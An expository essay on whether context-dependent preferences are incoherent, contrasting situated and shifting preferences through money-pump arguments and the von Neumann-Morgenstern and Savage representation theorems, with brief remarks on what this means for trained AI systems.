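# Whether preferences that depend on context are incoherent

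## What it means for a preference to depend on context

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, given their beliefs and desires. An agent is a person or anything else that can weigh options and act on them. The standard account, expected utility theory, assumes that each agent has one ranking of possible outcomes, but real agents often seem to have more than one. For example, someone may put work before leisure at the office and leisure before work at home. Philosophers and economists call such preferences context-dependent, and they disagree about whether people who have them are making a mistake.

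Part of the disagreement arises because "context-dependent" describes two kinds of agent. One has a single stable ranking of options that include their context, so it might rank tea in the office above coffee in the office. The other ranks the same options, context included, in different orders depending on where it is when it ranks them.

The question also matters for trained AI systems. Training shapes what a system does in particular situations, and it may produce values that are active only in some contexts. A hypothesis called shard theory starts from this idea. Whether such a system has one preference ranking or several affects which arguments about rational agents apply to it.

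### Preferences, outcomes and expected utility

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. An agent's preference relation, or ranking, consists of all its judgments about which options are better, worse or equally good. Theorists usually assume that a ranking is complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

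Some economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that underlies the choice. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) gives a reason to agree with the philosophers. If preferring tea is just being disposed to choose it, then the preference can neither explain nor justify the choice. This distinction is especially important here because two agents can make the same choices in every context and still rank things differently.

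The things an agent ranks also need a careful description. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. By this definition, "a biscuit" is seldom a final outcome. Schwarz observes in *Dietrich and List on reasons* that people also care whether taking the biscuit would be polite, and politeness is not a property of the biscuit itself.

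Utilities are numbers that measure a ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how far Bangkok lies above Amsterdam, we offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery looks exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so only the order and the relative distances carry information.

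The expected utility of a prospect X, which leads to the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, is the probability-weighted average of their utilities:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

In Bradley's example, a traveller with an appointment can walk and arrive a little late, or take a bus that may get stuck in traffic. Walking has a utility of −1 whatever the traffic. The bus has a utility of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If the probability of heavy traffic is one half, the expected utility of the bus is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. This is more than −1, so the traveller should take the bus.

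An agent's preferences are coherent, in the sense used here, if there is some utility function such that the agent always ranks prospects by their expected utility. This condition restricts how preferences fit together but not what they are about, so a person who prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff can be just as coherent as one who prefers the reverse. The best-known argument for the condition is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent who violates it, by its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose someone planning a holiday prefers Cardiff when they think about it on a weekday and Amsterdam when they think about the same holiday at the weekend. Each ranking may satisfy the condition by itself. The definition doesn't settle whether the person is coherent, because it doesn't specify whether the condition applies to each ranking separately or to the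 agent who has both.

### Ben's drinks and Ann's Saturday

Ben wants tea at the office and coffee at home. Ann can spend her one free Saturday finishing a report (R) or going on a hike (H). At work she ranks R above H, and at home she ranks H above R. Both rankings concern the same Saturday, and she knows the same facts about it in both places, including how much she would enjoy the hike and how much the unfinished report would bother her on Monday.

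Ben's preferences are *situated*. One utility function U(x, c) describes them, where x is the drink and c is the context in which he drinks it. His tastes come to two inequalities:

U(tea, office) > U(coffee, office)
U(coffee, home) > U(tea, home)

Ben's preference for coffee at home doesn't conflict with his preference for tea at the office, because the two preferences compare different pairs of outcomes. All four outcomes can fit in a single ranking. For example, coffee at home might have a utility of 5, tea at the office 4, coffee at the office 2 and tea at home 1. Ben can also use these numbers under uncertainty. Suppose he must order one drink for tomorrow morning and thinks he is equally likely to be at home or at the office. Tea has an expected utility of 2.5 and coffee 3.5, so he orders coffee, whether he is at home or at the office when he orders.

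Economists have a well-developed theory of a closely related case, in which the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which the agent receives it. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 2016) considers an agent with one ranking of acts and another of lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize. It shows that the agent maximizes expected utility with a utility function that varies with the state if and only if both rankings satisfy the standard axioms for expected utility and agree within each state. If we replace states with contexts, this function has the form of Ben's U(x, c).

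Ann's preferences are *shifting*. Here R and H are complete outcomes, which already include everything about the Saturday that she cares about, and it takes a family of functions u_c, one for each context, to describe how she ranks them:

u_work(R) > u_work(H)
u_home(H) > u_home(R)

No single function over R and H can represent these preferences, because it would have to give each a higher number than the other. In general, an agent's preferences shift when it orders some pair of prospects over the same complete outcomes differently in two contexts. Different numbers alone are not enough, since the zero and the unit of each scale are arbitrary. Preferences can shift even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. A traveller might always rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, but, with Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, give Bangkok a utility of 0.75 at home and 0.25 at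 work. This traveller would choose Bangkok over an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam at home, but would choose the gamble at work.

The letter c means different things in the two notations. In U(x, c) it marks where the thing happens, and in u_c it marks where the agent stands when judging. Bradley draws much the same distinction between locations of benefit and perspectives on benefit, and warns that they are easy to confuse because times, places and people can serve as either. A cold beer is good in the evening and bad during a philosophy lecture, which is a difference of location that one can recognize from any perspective. Bradley's example of a difference in perspective is a visit to the dentist next week, which looks like a good idea today but which the same person may think best avoided when next week comes, even though the visit itself hasn't changed.

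### The cross-context question

We can't tell the two kinds of agent apart just by watching what they choose on the spot. Ben drinks tea at the office and coffee at home. Another man might want to drink tea everywhere while he is at the office, and coffee everywhere once he is at home. Unlike Ben's, his preferences change when he moves between the two places, but the two men make the same choices as long as each chooses only what to drink at that moment.

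Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, find the same ambiguity in a more general setting. In their model, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties, attends to some of them, and picks the option whose bundle it ranks highest. They distinguish two ways context can affect this choice. A dinner guest who cares about politeness never takes the last fruit of its kind, so whether he finds taking a particular fruit polite depends on what else is in the basket. They call this context-relatedness. Another guest takes any fruit at random until the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and then takes the largest. The context changes which properties he attends to, which they call context-variance.

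Context-relatedness is close to situated preference and context-variance to shifting preference, but the match is imperfect because Dietrich and List keep the underlying ranking of bundles fixed and let only attention vary. They also point out that the choices their model generates can be read as reflecting either a constant ranking of options as the agent perceives them or a changing ranking of the options themselves. The model doesn't specify what the hungry guest, before he smells anything, wants to eat later, when the chocolate arrives.

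We can tell these cases apart by asking the agent, in one context, what it wants to happen in the other.

| Where the question comes up | Ben's drink at the office | Ben's drink at home | Ann's Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | tea | coffee | report |
| Home | tea | coffee | hike |

Ben's answers agree down each column. Even while drinking coffee at home, he wants tea at the office tomorrow. Ann's answers do not agree, because at work she wants to spend Saturday on the report even if she will make the final decision at home, where she would choose the hike.

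The question is about what the agent wants, not what the agent predicts they will want later. Ann may know at her desk that she will favour the hike by Friday evening. If she wanted Saturday to go however she will want it to go on Friday evening, she would already answer "the hike" at work, and there would be no conflict. A choice made in advance is often better evidence of what the agent wants than anything the agent says. For example, Ben can order his office tea from home, and Ann can promise her manager the report.

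*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a friend offers on Monday to deliver ice cream on Friday to someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end. That person should clearly ask for the chocolate. The pattern is the same as Ben's, but spread over a week. In the second, Pettigrew's brother is told that he might learn to like broccoli. He replies that he wouldn't want to, because then he would end up eating it and he hates it. His reply is funny because he judges a later meal by today's taste.

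Fernando, in another of Pettigrew's examples, is in Ann's position. His pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and the decision is binding. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His ranking of these two uses of the same money at the same date changes over time.

### Changes of belief, changes of circumstance and mistakes

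An agent can reverse its choice between contexts without having either kind of context-dependent preference. The most common reason is that it has learned something. Bradley's traveller does best to take the bus as long as the probability of heavy traffic is below two thirds. If the radio reports roadworks and that probability rises to 0.8, the expected utility of the bus falls to −1.4 and walking is better, although the utilities of the outcomes have not changed. If Ann favoured the report at work only because she had seen a forecast of rain there, showing her the forecast at home would lead her to favour it there too. But by stipulation she has the same information in both places, and her rankings still conflict.

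The means that serve a fixed end can also change with circumstances. Pettigrew imagines that £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday. Someone who prefers the pounds on Monday and the dollars on Friday values purchasing power on both days. Schwarz makes a similar point about umbrellas. Rain is a good reason to carry one, but most people care about staying dry rather than about rain itself, and the weather determines whether an umbrella helps.

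The cross-context question does not separate these people from Ben, because their answers agree across contexts as his do, but asking why a preference changes with context does. If Ben drinks tea at the office only because the coffee there is bad, he will switch to coffee if the office gets a better machine, and his constant preference is for a drink that tastes good. If he would still want tea with a better machine, because tea is part of what he likes about a working day, then the office itself belongs in the description of the outcome.

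Pettigrew accepts that the shifts in the ice cream and currency examples are changes of means to a constant end, but he does not think every shift is. His counterexample is Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values fairly well, and the police, where she would come to value conformity more and would then be slightly better satisfied. The most plausible constant end is getting whatever she prefers at the time. But an agent with only that end would have to join the police, and would give up any of its present values whenever the replacements were easier to satisfy. Pettigrew thinks that this gives too little weight to what she values now. The same objection applies to Ann, who cares at work whether the report gets done. If all she ever wanted was to follow her current ranking, she would not care, so long as she later stopped wanting it done.

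A context-dependent preference also differs from a mistake. If Ann picks the hike because she misread the report's due date, she will take the choice back as soon as she notices. Her two rankings survive that kind of correction because she hasn't overlooked any fact in either place. Framing effects are harder to classify. Dietrich and List cite Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which people reversed their choice between the same two options after a slight change of wording that conveyed no new information. If a participant sees both wordings side by side and withdraws one of the answers, that answer was a mistake. If the participant still ranks the options differently under each wording, the wording is a context like any other, and the participant's preferences depend on it.

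## How a money pump works against one fixed ranking

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) presented the first money pump as a story about a job offer. Mr. S can become a full professor on $5,000 a year (A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Each comparison seems reasonable by itself, but together they form a cycle.

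In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson retells the story with a corrupt dean. The candidate has contract A. The dean hints that contract C might be available, and the candidate slips him $20 for it. The candidate then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He has now lost $60 and has the contract he started with, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

Davidson and colleagues thought that Mr. S had a problem even before his preferences led him to pay bribes. They defined a rational choice as one where the chooser prefers no other option to the one selected. Mr. S can't make such a choice among the three posts, because whichever he takes, he prefers one of the others.

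One payment is enough for a money pump, so the dean can make the first two swaps for free and charge $20 only for the last. The pump works only if Mr. S prefers A− to B, where A− is the full professorship minus $20, and someone might try to escape it by never paying for anything. Gustafsson replies that anyone who really prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, so they should be willing to pay some sum, however small, to get A instead of B.

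### How foresight stops the pump, and how paying first restarts it

Mr. S took each offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who knew what was coming could stop the pump. Suppose Mr. S knows all three offers in advance and reasons back from the end:

1. If he ever held B, he would pay to swap it for A, because he prefers A− to B.
2. So if he held C and swapped it for B, he would end up with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would keep C.
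3. So if he swaps A for C now, he will end up with C. He prefers C to A, so he makes this swap and refuses the next.

He leaves as an assistant professor and has paid the dean nothing, though his preferences are still cyclic.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) gets around this defence with an exploiter who repeats any offer that Mr. S refuses, up to a total of three offers. Refusing a swap therefore no longer guarantees that Mr. S keeps what he has, and backward reasoning leads him to accept all three swaps and pay. But this reasoning requires Mr. S to predict what he would do after making a mistake. Someone who has just chosen irrationally may have reason to doubt that they will choose rationally next time, and the reasoning fails if Mr. S has such doubts.

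*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents the Upfront Money Pump, which avoids this difficulty. Mr. S again starts with A and knows the whole plan. The dean first asks for $20 to leave him alone with the full professorship. If Mr. S refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if he refuses again, to swap A for C at no charge. The offers stop once Mr. S accepts one. The table works back from the last offer.

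| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accepts, because he prefers C to A |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, because he would accept the third offer | Accepts, because he prefers B to C |
| First: pay $20 to keep A | A− | B, because he would accept the second offer | Pays, because he prefers A− to B |

Mr. S pays $20 for a contract that he could have kept for free by refusing three times. He pays because he can predict what he would do later.

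The argument's only assumption about Mr. S's future conduct is that he remains rational, and trusts himself to, as long as he has made no irrational choice. It doesn't assume that he would stay rational after a mistake. Suppose that refusing both the first and the second offer were rational. Mr. S would then still be rational at the third offer and would take C. Knowing this at the second offer, he should have taken B, so refusing it was not rational. Now suppose only that refusing the first offer is rational. He will then take B at the second, but he prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer was not rational either.

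The loss can also be much larger than $20. Suppose that a difference of one cent never reverses any of Mr. S's three preferences, however much he pays for the posts. The dean can then make a very long series of offers, each a cent cheaper than the last, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that Mr. S would pay over a million dollars at the start.

Paying $20 is the best Mr. S can do, given what he expects of himself. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible but holds that the preferences behind it are irrational. Mr. S can't count on himself to refuse all three offers, and the only reason is that his preferences form a cycle.

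Another defence is what the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls self-regulation, the rule that an agent should avoid, where possible, any option that could lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list. Mr. S would not pick A− from a list that also contained A, so he would refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that the argument by contradiction still applies to Mr. S, and also constructs a pump that the rule can't stop. Suppose a fair draw will give Mr. S one of the three posts. He can pay a small sum now to keep the draw as it is. If he doesn't, the dean will offer after the draw to swap his post for the one he prefers to it, for twice that sum. He would always accept, so refusing to pay now leaves him with the same equal chances of the three posts at double the price. Both options lead to something he would not have picked from the full list, so the rule excludes neither, and he pays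 now.

Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, gets the same result without backward reasoning. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for vanilla plus some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. By her own preferences, each trade improves her holdings whatever she does about the others, so she should make all three. She ends up with the same three pints and less money. But this works only if her preference between two flavours doesn't depend on what else she has, and only if accepting one trade doesn't cause her to accept or refuse another. The Upfront Money Pump needs neither condition, so it is the stronger argument against cycles in general. Even so, Gustafsson (2024) complains in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*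 that the point "has not quite caught on yet".

### What the argument assumes

A money pump shows something about Mr. S's preferences only if he knows the whole set-up from the start, because a dean who knew more than the other person could take money from anyone, however coherent their preferences.

The backward reasoning also depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still open at a choice affect what it is rational to choose there. When Mr. S imagines reaching the third offer, he compares A with C and ignores how he got there. Someone who planned to refuse every offer, and kept to the plan even when C looked better than A, would leave with A and all his money. Gustafsson argues that such resolute choice is irrational. Mr. S might also insist that a full professorship he has needlessly paid for is a different and worse outcome than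 A−, but Gustafsson restricts which differences between outcomes may count.

Gustafsson takes it to be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He also holds that if a set of preferences would force an agent to do something irrational in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. On this view, Mr. S's preferences are irrational even if he never meets a corrupt dean.

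Whether anyone actually builds a money pump does affect what we can predict. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people in AI safety often conclude from money pumps that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A pump that no one ever builds can't support that prediction by itself, since an agent that never encounters one loses nothing.

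The assumption that matters most for context-dependent preferences is that the ranking stays the same from the first offer to the last. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz state explicitly that if Mr. S exchanged A for C, he would still prefer B to C. Dougherty likewise considers only agents who keep their preferences throughout, on the grounds that the question is whether it is rational to have those preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S uses a single ranking both to decide what he wants now and to predict what he would choose later. If his ranking were going to change before the third offer, he would have to make the prediction with a different ranking, and the table above would no longer describe him.

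Some critics object that agents should be free to revise their preferences along the way. Gustafsson agrees that revising them is not irrational, but thinks this does not defend cyclic preferences. If Mr. S has to give up his cyclic preferences to avoid paying the dean, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

This reply doesn't extend to Ann, who ranks the report above the hike at work and the hike above the report at home. She has no cycle to give up in either place. The contrast is clearer in Gustafsson's response to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compared the victim of a money pump to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden argued that they can reach this result without either being irrational. Gustafsson answers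 that the players have a dilemma only because they want different things, whereas Mr. S wants the same things at every step and should be able to cooperate with himself. But Ann wants different things at work and at home, so this answer doesn't apply to her, and any case against her preferences needs another argument.

### Which axioms the pumps support

Besides defending the absence of cycles, Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, three of the four axioms that together imply expected utility theory for prospects with finitely many outcomes.

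Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange violates completeness. Suppose they still can't compare the two when the apple costs a penny. They might swap the apple for the orange and then pay a penny to swap back, without ever choosing something they like less than the alternative. They don't have to make the second swap, though, so Gustafsson builds a longer pump for agents who avoid any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. This caution leads them to pay at the start.

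Some rankings violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences, for instance when someone prefers A to B but finds C as good as each of them. Gustafsson makes some options slightly worse, which breaks the ties and produces a cycle to which the Upfront Money Pump applies. This step assumes that a small loss always breaks a tie. For people who reject that assumption, Gustafsson gives a second derivation that uses gambles over A, B and C.

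Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. They hold the toss between B and C, and a seller tells them that if it comes up B, they can swap it for A. They know they would accept, so they effectively hold the toss between A and C, which they like less. They will pay a small sum now to cancel the later offer, although they could have kept their original toss for free by refusing the swap.

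Gustafsson can't construct a true money pump for continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely large differences in preference. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse to accept any chance of death, however tiny, for the second bar. This person would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying, or even a chance a trillion times smaller. The seller gives almost nothing in return, but the buyer does get slightly better odds, so they haven't paid for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson still finds this behaviour irrational but concedes that the principle behind the verdict may be less plausible.

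The full money-pump defence of transitivity relies on completeness, and the defence of the version of independence that expected utility theory needs relies on both completeness and transitivity. But the pump for completeness is disputed. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money pumps establish their conclusions only with substantive assumptions, and that one assumption they require is probably false. The Upfront Money Pump against strict cycles doesn't depend on completeness, so even if the pump for completeness fails, Mr. S still needs another way to avoid being pumped.

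### A cycle across three contexts

Suppose a man chooses a drink in three places. At the office he takes tea over coffee, at home he takes coffee over water, and at the gym he takes water over tea. If we ignore the places, he prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, just as Mr. S prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Davidson and colleagues saw that Mr. S's choices are hard to interpret because he makes them at different times, so each could come from a ranking that is consistent at that moment. They therefore preferred to treat preferences as dispositions that a person has over a period of time, and choices as evidence for those dispositions. They would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S if they learned he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices.

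Piper (2014) goes further in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, arguing that a cycle can exist only across choices made at different times. Someone who picks one of three posts on a single occasion shows only which one he prefers most. Piper's conclusion follows if preferences are only what choices reveal. But if they are judgements or dispositions, a person can have all three cyclic preferences at once, though an observer would still have to gather the evidence one choice at a time.

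At least three different men could have made the choices we recorded. One is Ben, who likes different drinks in different places. Another has a ranking that changes when he moves from place to place. The third has the same cyclic ranking everywhere. We can tell them apart by asking each man, in all three places, how he ranks the drinks he could have with tomorrow's lunch at the office.

| Where we ask | Ben | Man with a shifting ranking | Man with a cyclic ranking |
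|---|---|---|---|
| Office | tea, then coffee, then water | tea, then coffee, then water | tea over coffee, coffee over water, water over tea |
| Home | tea, then coffee, then water | coffee, then water, then tea | the same cycle |
| Gym | tea, then coffee, then water | water, then tea, then coffee | the same cycle |

Suppose each man has a voucher for tea with that lunch, and a seller tries the Upfront Money Pump on him, making all the offers in one place. The seller first asks for a small payment to go away, then offers coffee for tea, and then water for tea. The man with the cyclic ranking pays, wherever he is. Ben refuses everything and keeps his tea. The man with the shifting ranking does the same at the office. At home he refuses to pay and accepts the coffee. At the gym he refuses to pay and turns down the coffee because he is waiting for the water. In each place he gets the drink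 he likes best there without paying. A seller who followed him from one place to another might do better, but his ranking would then not stay fixed.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a general way to deal with such apparent cycles. If someone's valuations change with time, they say, we can treat the same thing at different times as different options. This works for Ben, but less easily for the man with the shifting ranking, who is ranking drinks for the same lunch in all three places. But he doesn't have a cyclic ranking either. To show that someone does, we would need to find all three preferences in a single context.

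## What the representation theorems require and leave open

Money pumps are meant to show what is wrong with violating the axioms of expected utility theory. A representation theorem proves that an agent whose ranking satisfies certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The three best-known theorems differ in what the agent ranks, and therefore in where a context such as the office can enter.

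### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: ranking lotteries

In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, the agent ranks lotteries. A lottery L assigns a probability L(ω) to each outcome ω in a finite set Ω, and the agent takes these probabilities as given. We write L ≽ M if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L to M. The mixture pL + (1−p)N yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries L, M and N.

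| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over along a chain | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Independence | Mixing both sides with the same third lottery changes nothing | If L ≻ M and 0 < p < 1, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N |
| Continuity | No lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it fails to be outweighed | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |

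A ranking satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes in Ω. Any other function that represents the ranking has the form au + b with a > 0, so it differs from u only in its zero and its unit.

The proof generalizes the holiday example, in which Bangkok was exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a matching gamble between the best and worst outcomes that is exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. This leaves a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ L(ω)u(ω). The agent prefers the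 lottery for which this chance is higher.

The theorem doesn't restrict what Ω contains, so an outcome can include its context. If tea at the office and tea at home are separate members of Ω, Ben's four utilities form an ordinary utility function. We can also give each context its own ranking. Given two lotteries between the report and the hike, Ann at work prefers the one more likely to give her the report, and we call this ranking ≽_work. At home she prefers the one more likely to give her the hike, and we call this ranking ≽_home. Each ranking satisfies all four axioms, so applying the theorem to each gives two utility functions, u_work and u_home.

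Each axiom restricts how one ranking orders lotteries at one time, and none connects these rankings to each other, so Ann's shifting preferences violate no axiom at any moment. To exclude them, we would need another axiom, such as that L ≽_c M if and only if L ≽_d M for all contexts c and d. Every u_c would then be a rescaled version of every other. Without that axiom, the functions' scales are unrelated. We could multiply u_home by a hundred without changing Ann's preferences at home, so we can't infer from the functions whether she cares more about the report at work than about the hike at home.

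We could combine all of Ann's preferences into one ranking by ignoring the subscripts. This ranking would contain both R ≽ H and H ≽ R, which would make her indifferent between the report and the hike. Let H+ be the hike plus £1, and suppose that a pound is too little to change her mind at work. The combined ranking then makes her indifferent between R and H+ as well, although she prefers H+ to H in both places. This violates transitivity, because H ≽ R and R ≽ H+ but not H ≽ H+. But Ann doesn't have this ranking at work or at home, and it exists only because we combined her two rankings.

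Another way to combine them is to rank one lottery at least as high as another only if Ann does so in both places. The result is transitive but incomplete, since it doesn't rank R against H. Bradley describes how a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking, with one option ranking at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. For Ann, the set would contain u_work and u_home. The combined ranking would capture what her two rankings agree on, but not the definite preference between R and H that she has in each place.

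The same issue arises when researchers use representation theorems as tests, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes doing with AI models. One of its tests relies on economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that choices from budgets are consistent with maximizing some utility function if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Suppose a shopper buys two teas for £4 at the office, where two coffees cost £2, and two coffees for £4 at home, where two teas cost £2. Each purchase satisfies the axiom by itself, but the two together violate it, because the shopper chose each pair of drinks when the other pair was cheaper. If we count office tea and home tea as different goods, the violation disappears. So a model that fails such a test on choices pooled from several contexts might have Ben's kind of preferences, Ann's kind, or preferences that are inconsistent even within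 one context.

### Savage: ranking acts

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the agent knows the probabilities, whereas Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. Savage's agent ranks acts, which are functions from states of the world to outcomes. If Ben orders tea for tomorrow without knowing where he will be, his act gives him tea both in the state where he is at the office and in the state where he is at home. A context can therefore be part of the state, part of the outcome or, as before, a subscript on the whole ranking.

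As Bradley lays out the axioms, the ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must cover every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could perform it. The Sure-Thing Principle requires that when two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the agent compare them only by what they yield if the event occurs. To find out which of two events the agent thinks more probable, we offer a choice between a bet that pays a prize if the first occurs and a bet that pays the same prize if the second does. Another axiom ensures that this test can compare any two events. With two more technical axioms and one called state-independence, Savage proved that there is exactly one probability function Pr for which some utility function u ranks acts by

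EU(f) = Σ Pr(s)u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s.

State-independence requires that if the agent ranks one outcome above another, it also does so given any event it considers possible. The betting test needs a condition like this, because a bet reveals beliefs only if the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever event occurs. Someone who likes ice cream only in hot weather may bet that tomorrow will be hot if the prize is ice cream, even if they think a cold day is more likely.

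If the outcomes are simply "tea" and "coffee", Ben's preferences violate state-independence, because he prefers tea given that he is at the office and coffee given that he is at home. Ann's preferences don't violate it, since R and H already include everything she cares about. At work she prefers R to H in every state of the world, and at home she prefers H to R in every state. So Ben violates one of Savage's axioms even though his preferences agree across contexts, while Ann violates none even though hers conflict.

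The fault seems to be in how we described Ben's outcomes, not in Ben. Bradley gives a similar counterexample, in which someone prefers £100 to a case of wine but would rather have the wine if inflation is high. Bradley concludes that state-independence is a reasonable requirement only if the outcomes are described in enough detail to settle how desirable they are. Mamou (2018) similarly argues in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to test whether a given description does.

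The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that a consequence is ultimately an experience, which suggests that it has the same value whatever state of the world produces it. Bradley disagrees because even the value of an experience depends on the circumstances. Most people would rather be amused than sad, but not when a close friend has just died. Describing the consequence as "tea at the office" would restore state-independence, but Savage's agent would then also have to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields tea at the office when the agent is at home.

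### State-dependent utility and what choices can't reveal

Another option is to drop state-independence and let the utility of an outcome vary with the state:

EU(f) = Σ Pr(s)v_s(f(s))

If the states are contexts, v_s(x) is Ben's U(x, c) in different notation. Bradley shows that Savage's ordering axioms and the Sure-Thing Principle, with some technical conditions, are enough for a representation of this form. But these assumptions determine only the product of probability and utility in each state, and many different pairs of probability and utility give the same product.

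For example, suppose a café offers to deliver Ben a free slice of cake tomorrow, either to his office or to his home. He gets the cake only if he is there when it arrives, and getting no cake has a utility of 0 in both places. The table shows two combinations of beliefs and utilities he might have.

| | Probability of office, home | Utility of cake at office, at home | Expected utility of office delivery | Expected utility of home delivery |
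|---|---|---|---|---|
| First combination | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Second combination | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.5, 5 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

In the first combination, Ben thinks the two places equally likely and cares twice as much about having cake at the office. In the second, he thinks the office four times as likely as home and cares twice as much about having cake at home. He chooses the office delivery either way. If we rescale all his other utilities in each place by the same factors, the two combinations rank all the acts he could choose in the same order, so we can't tell from his choices alone how likely he thinks each context is or how much is at stake for him there.

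Economists call this the identification problem. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal the 10%. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

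Some theorists have argued that the problem doesn't matter, because every way of dividing the products predicts the same choices. Tsakas replies that we often want to know people's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their choices. For example, an investor may ask an expert about future house prices without caring whether the expert buys a house. But the problem doesn't matter for judging coherence. Ben maximizes expected utility under both combinations, so we can know that his preferences are coherent without knowing which combination is his.

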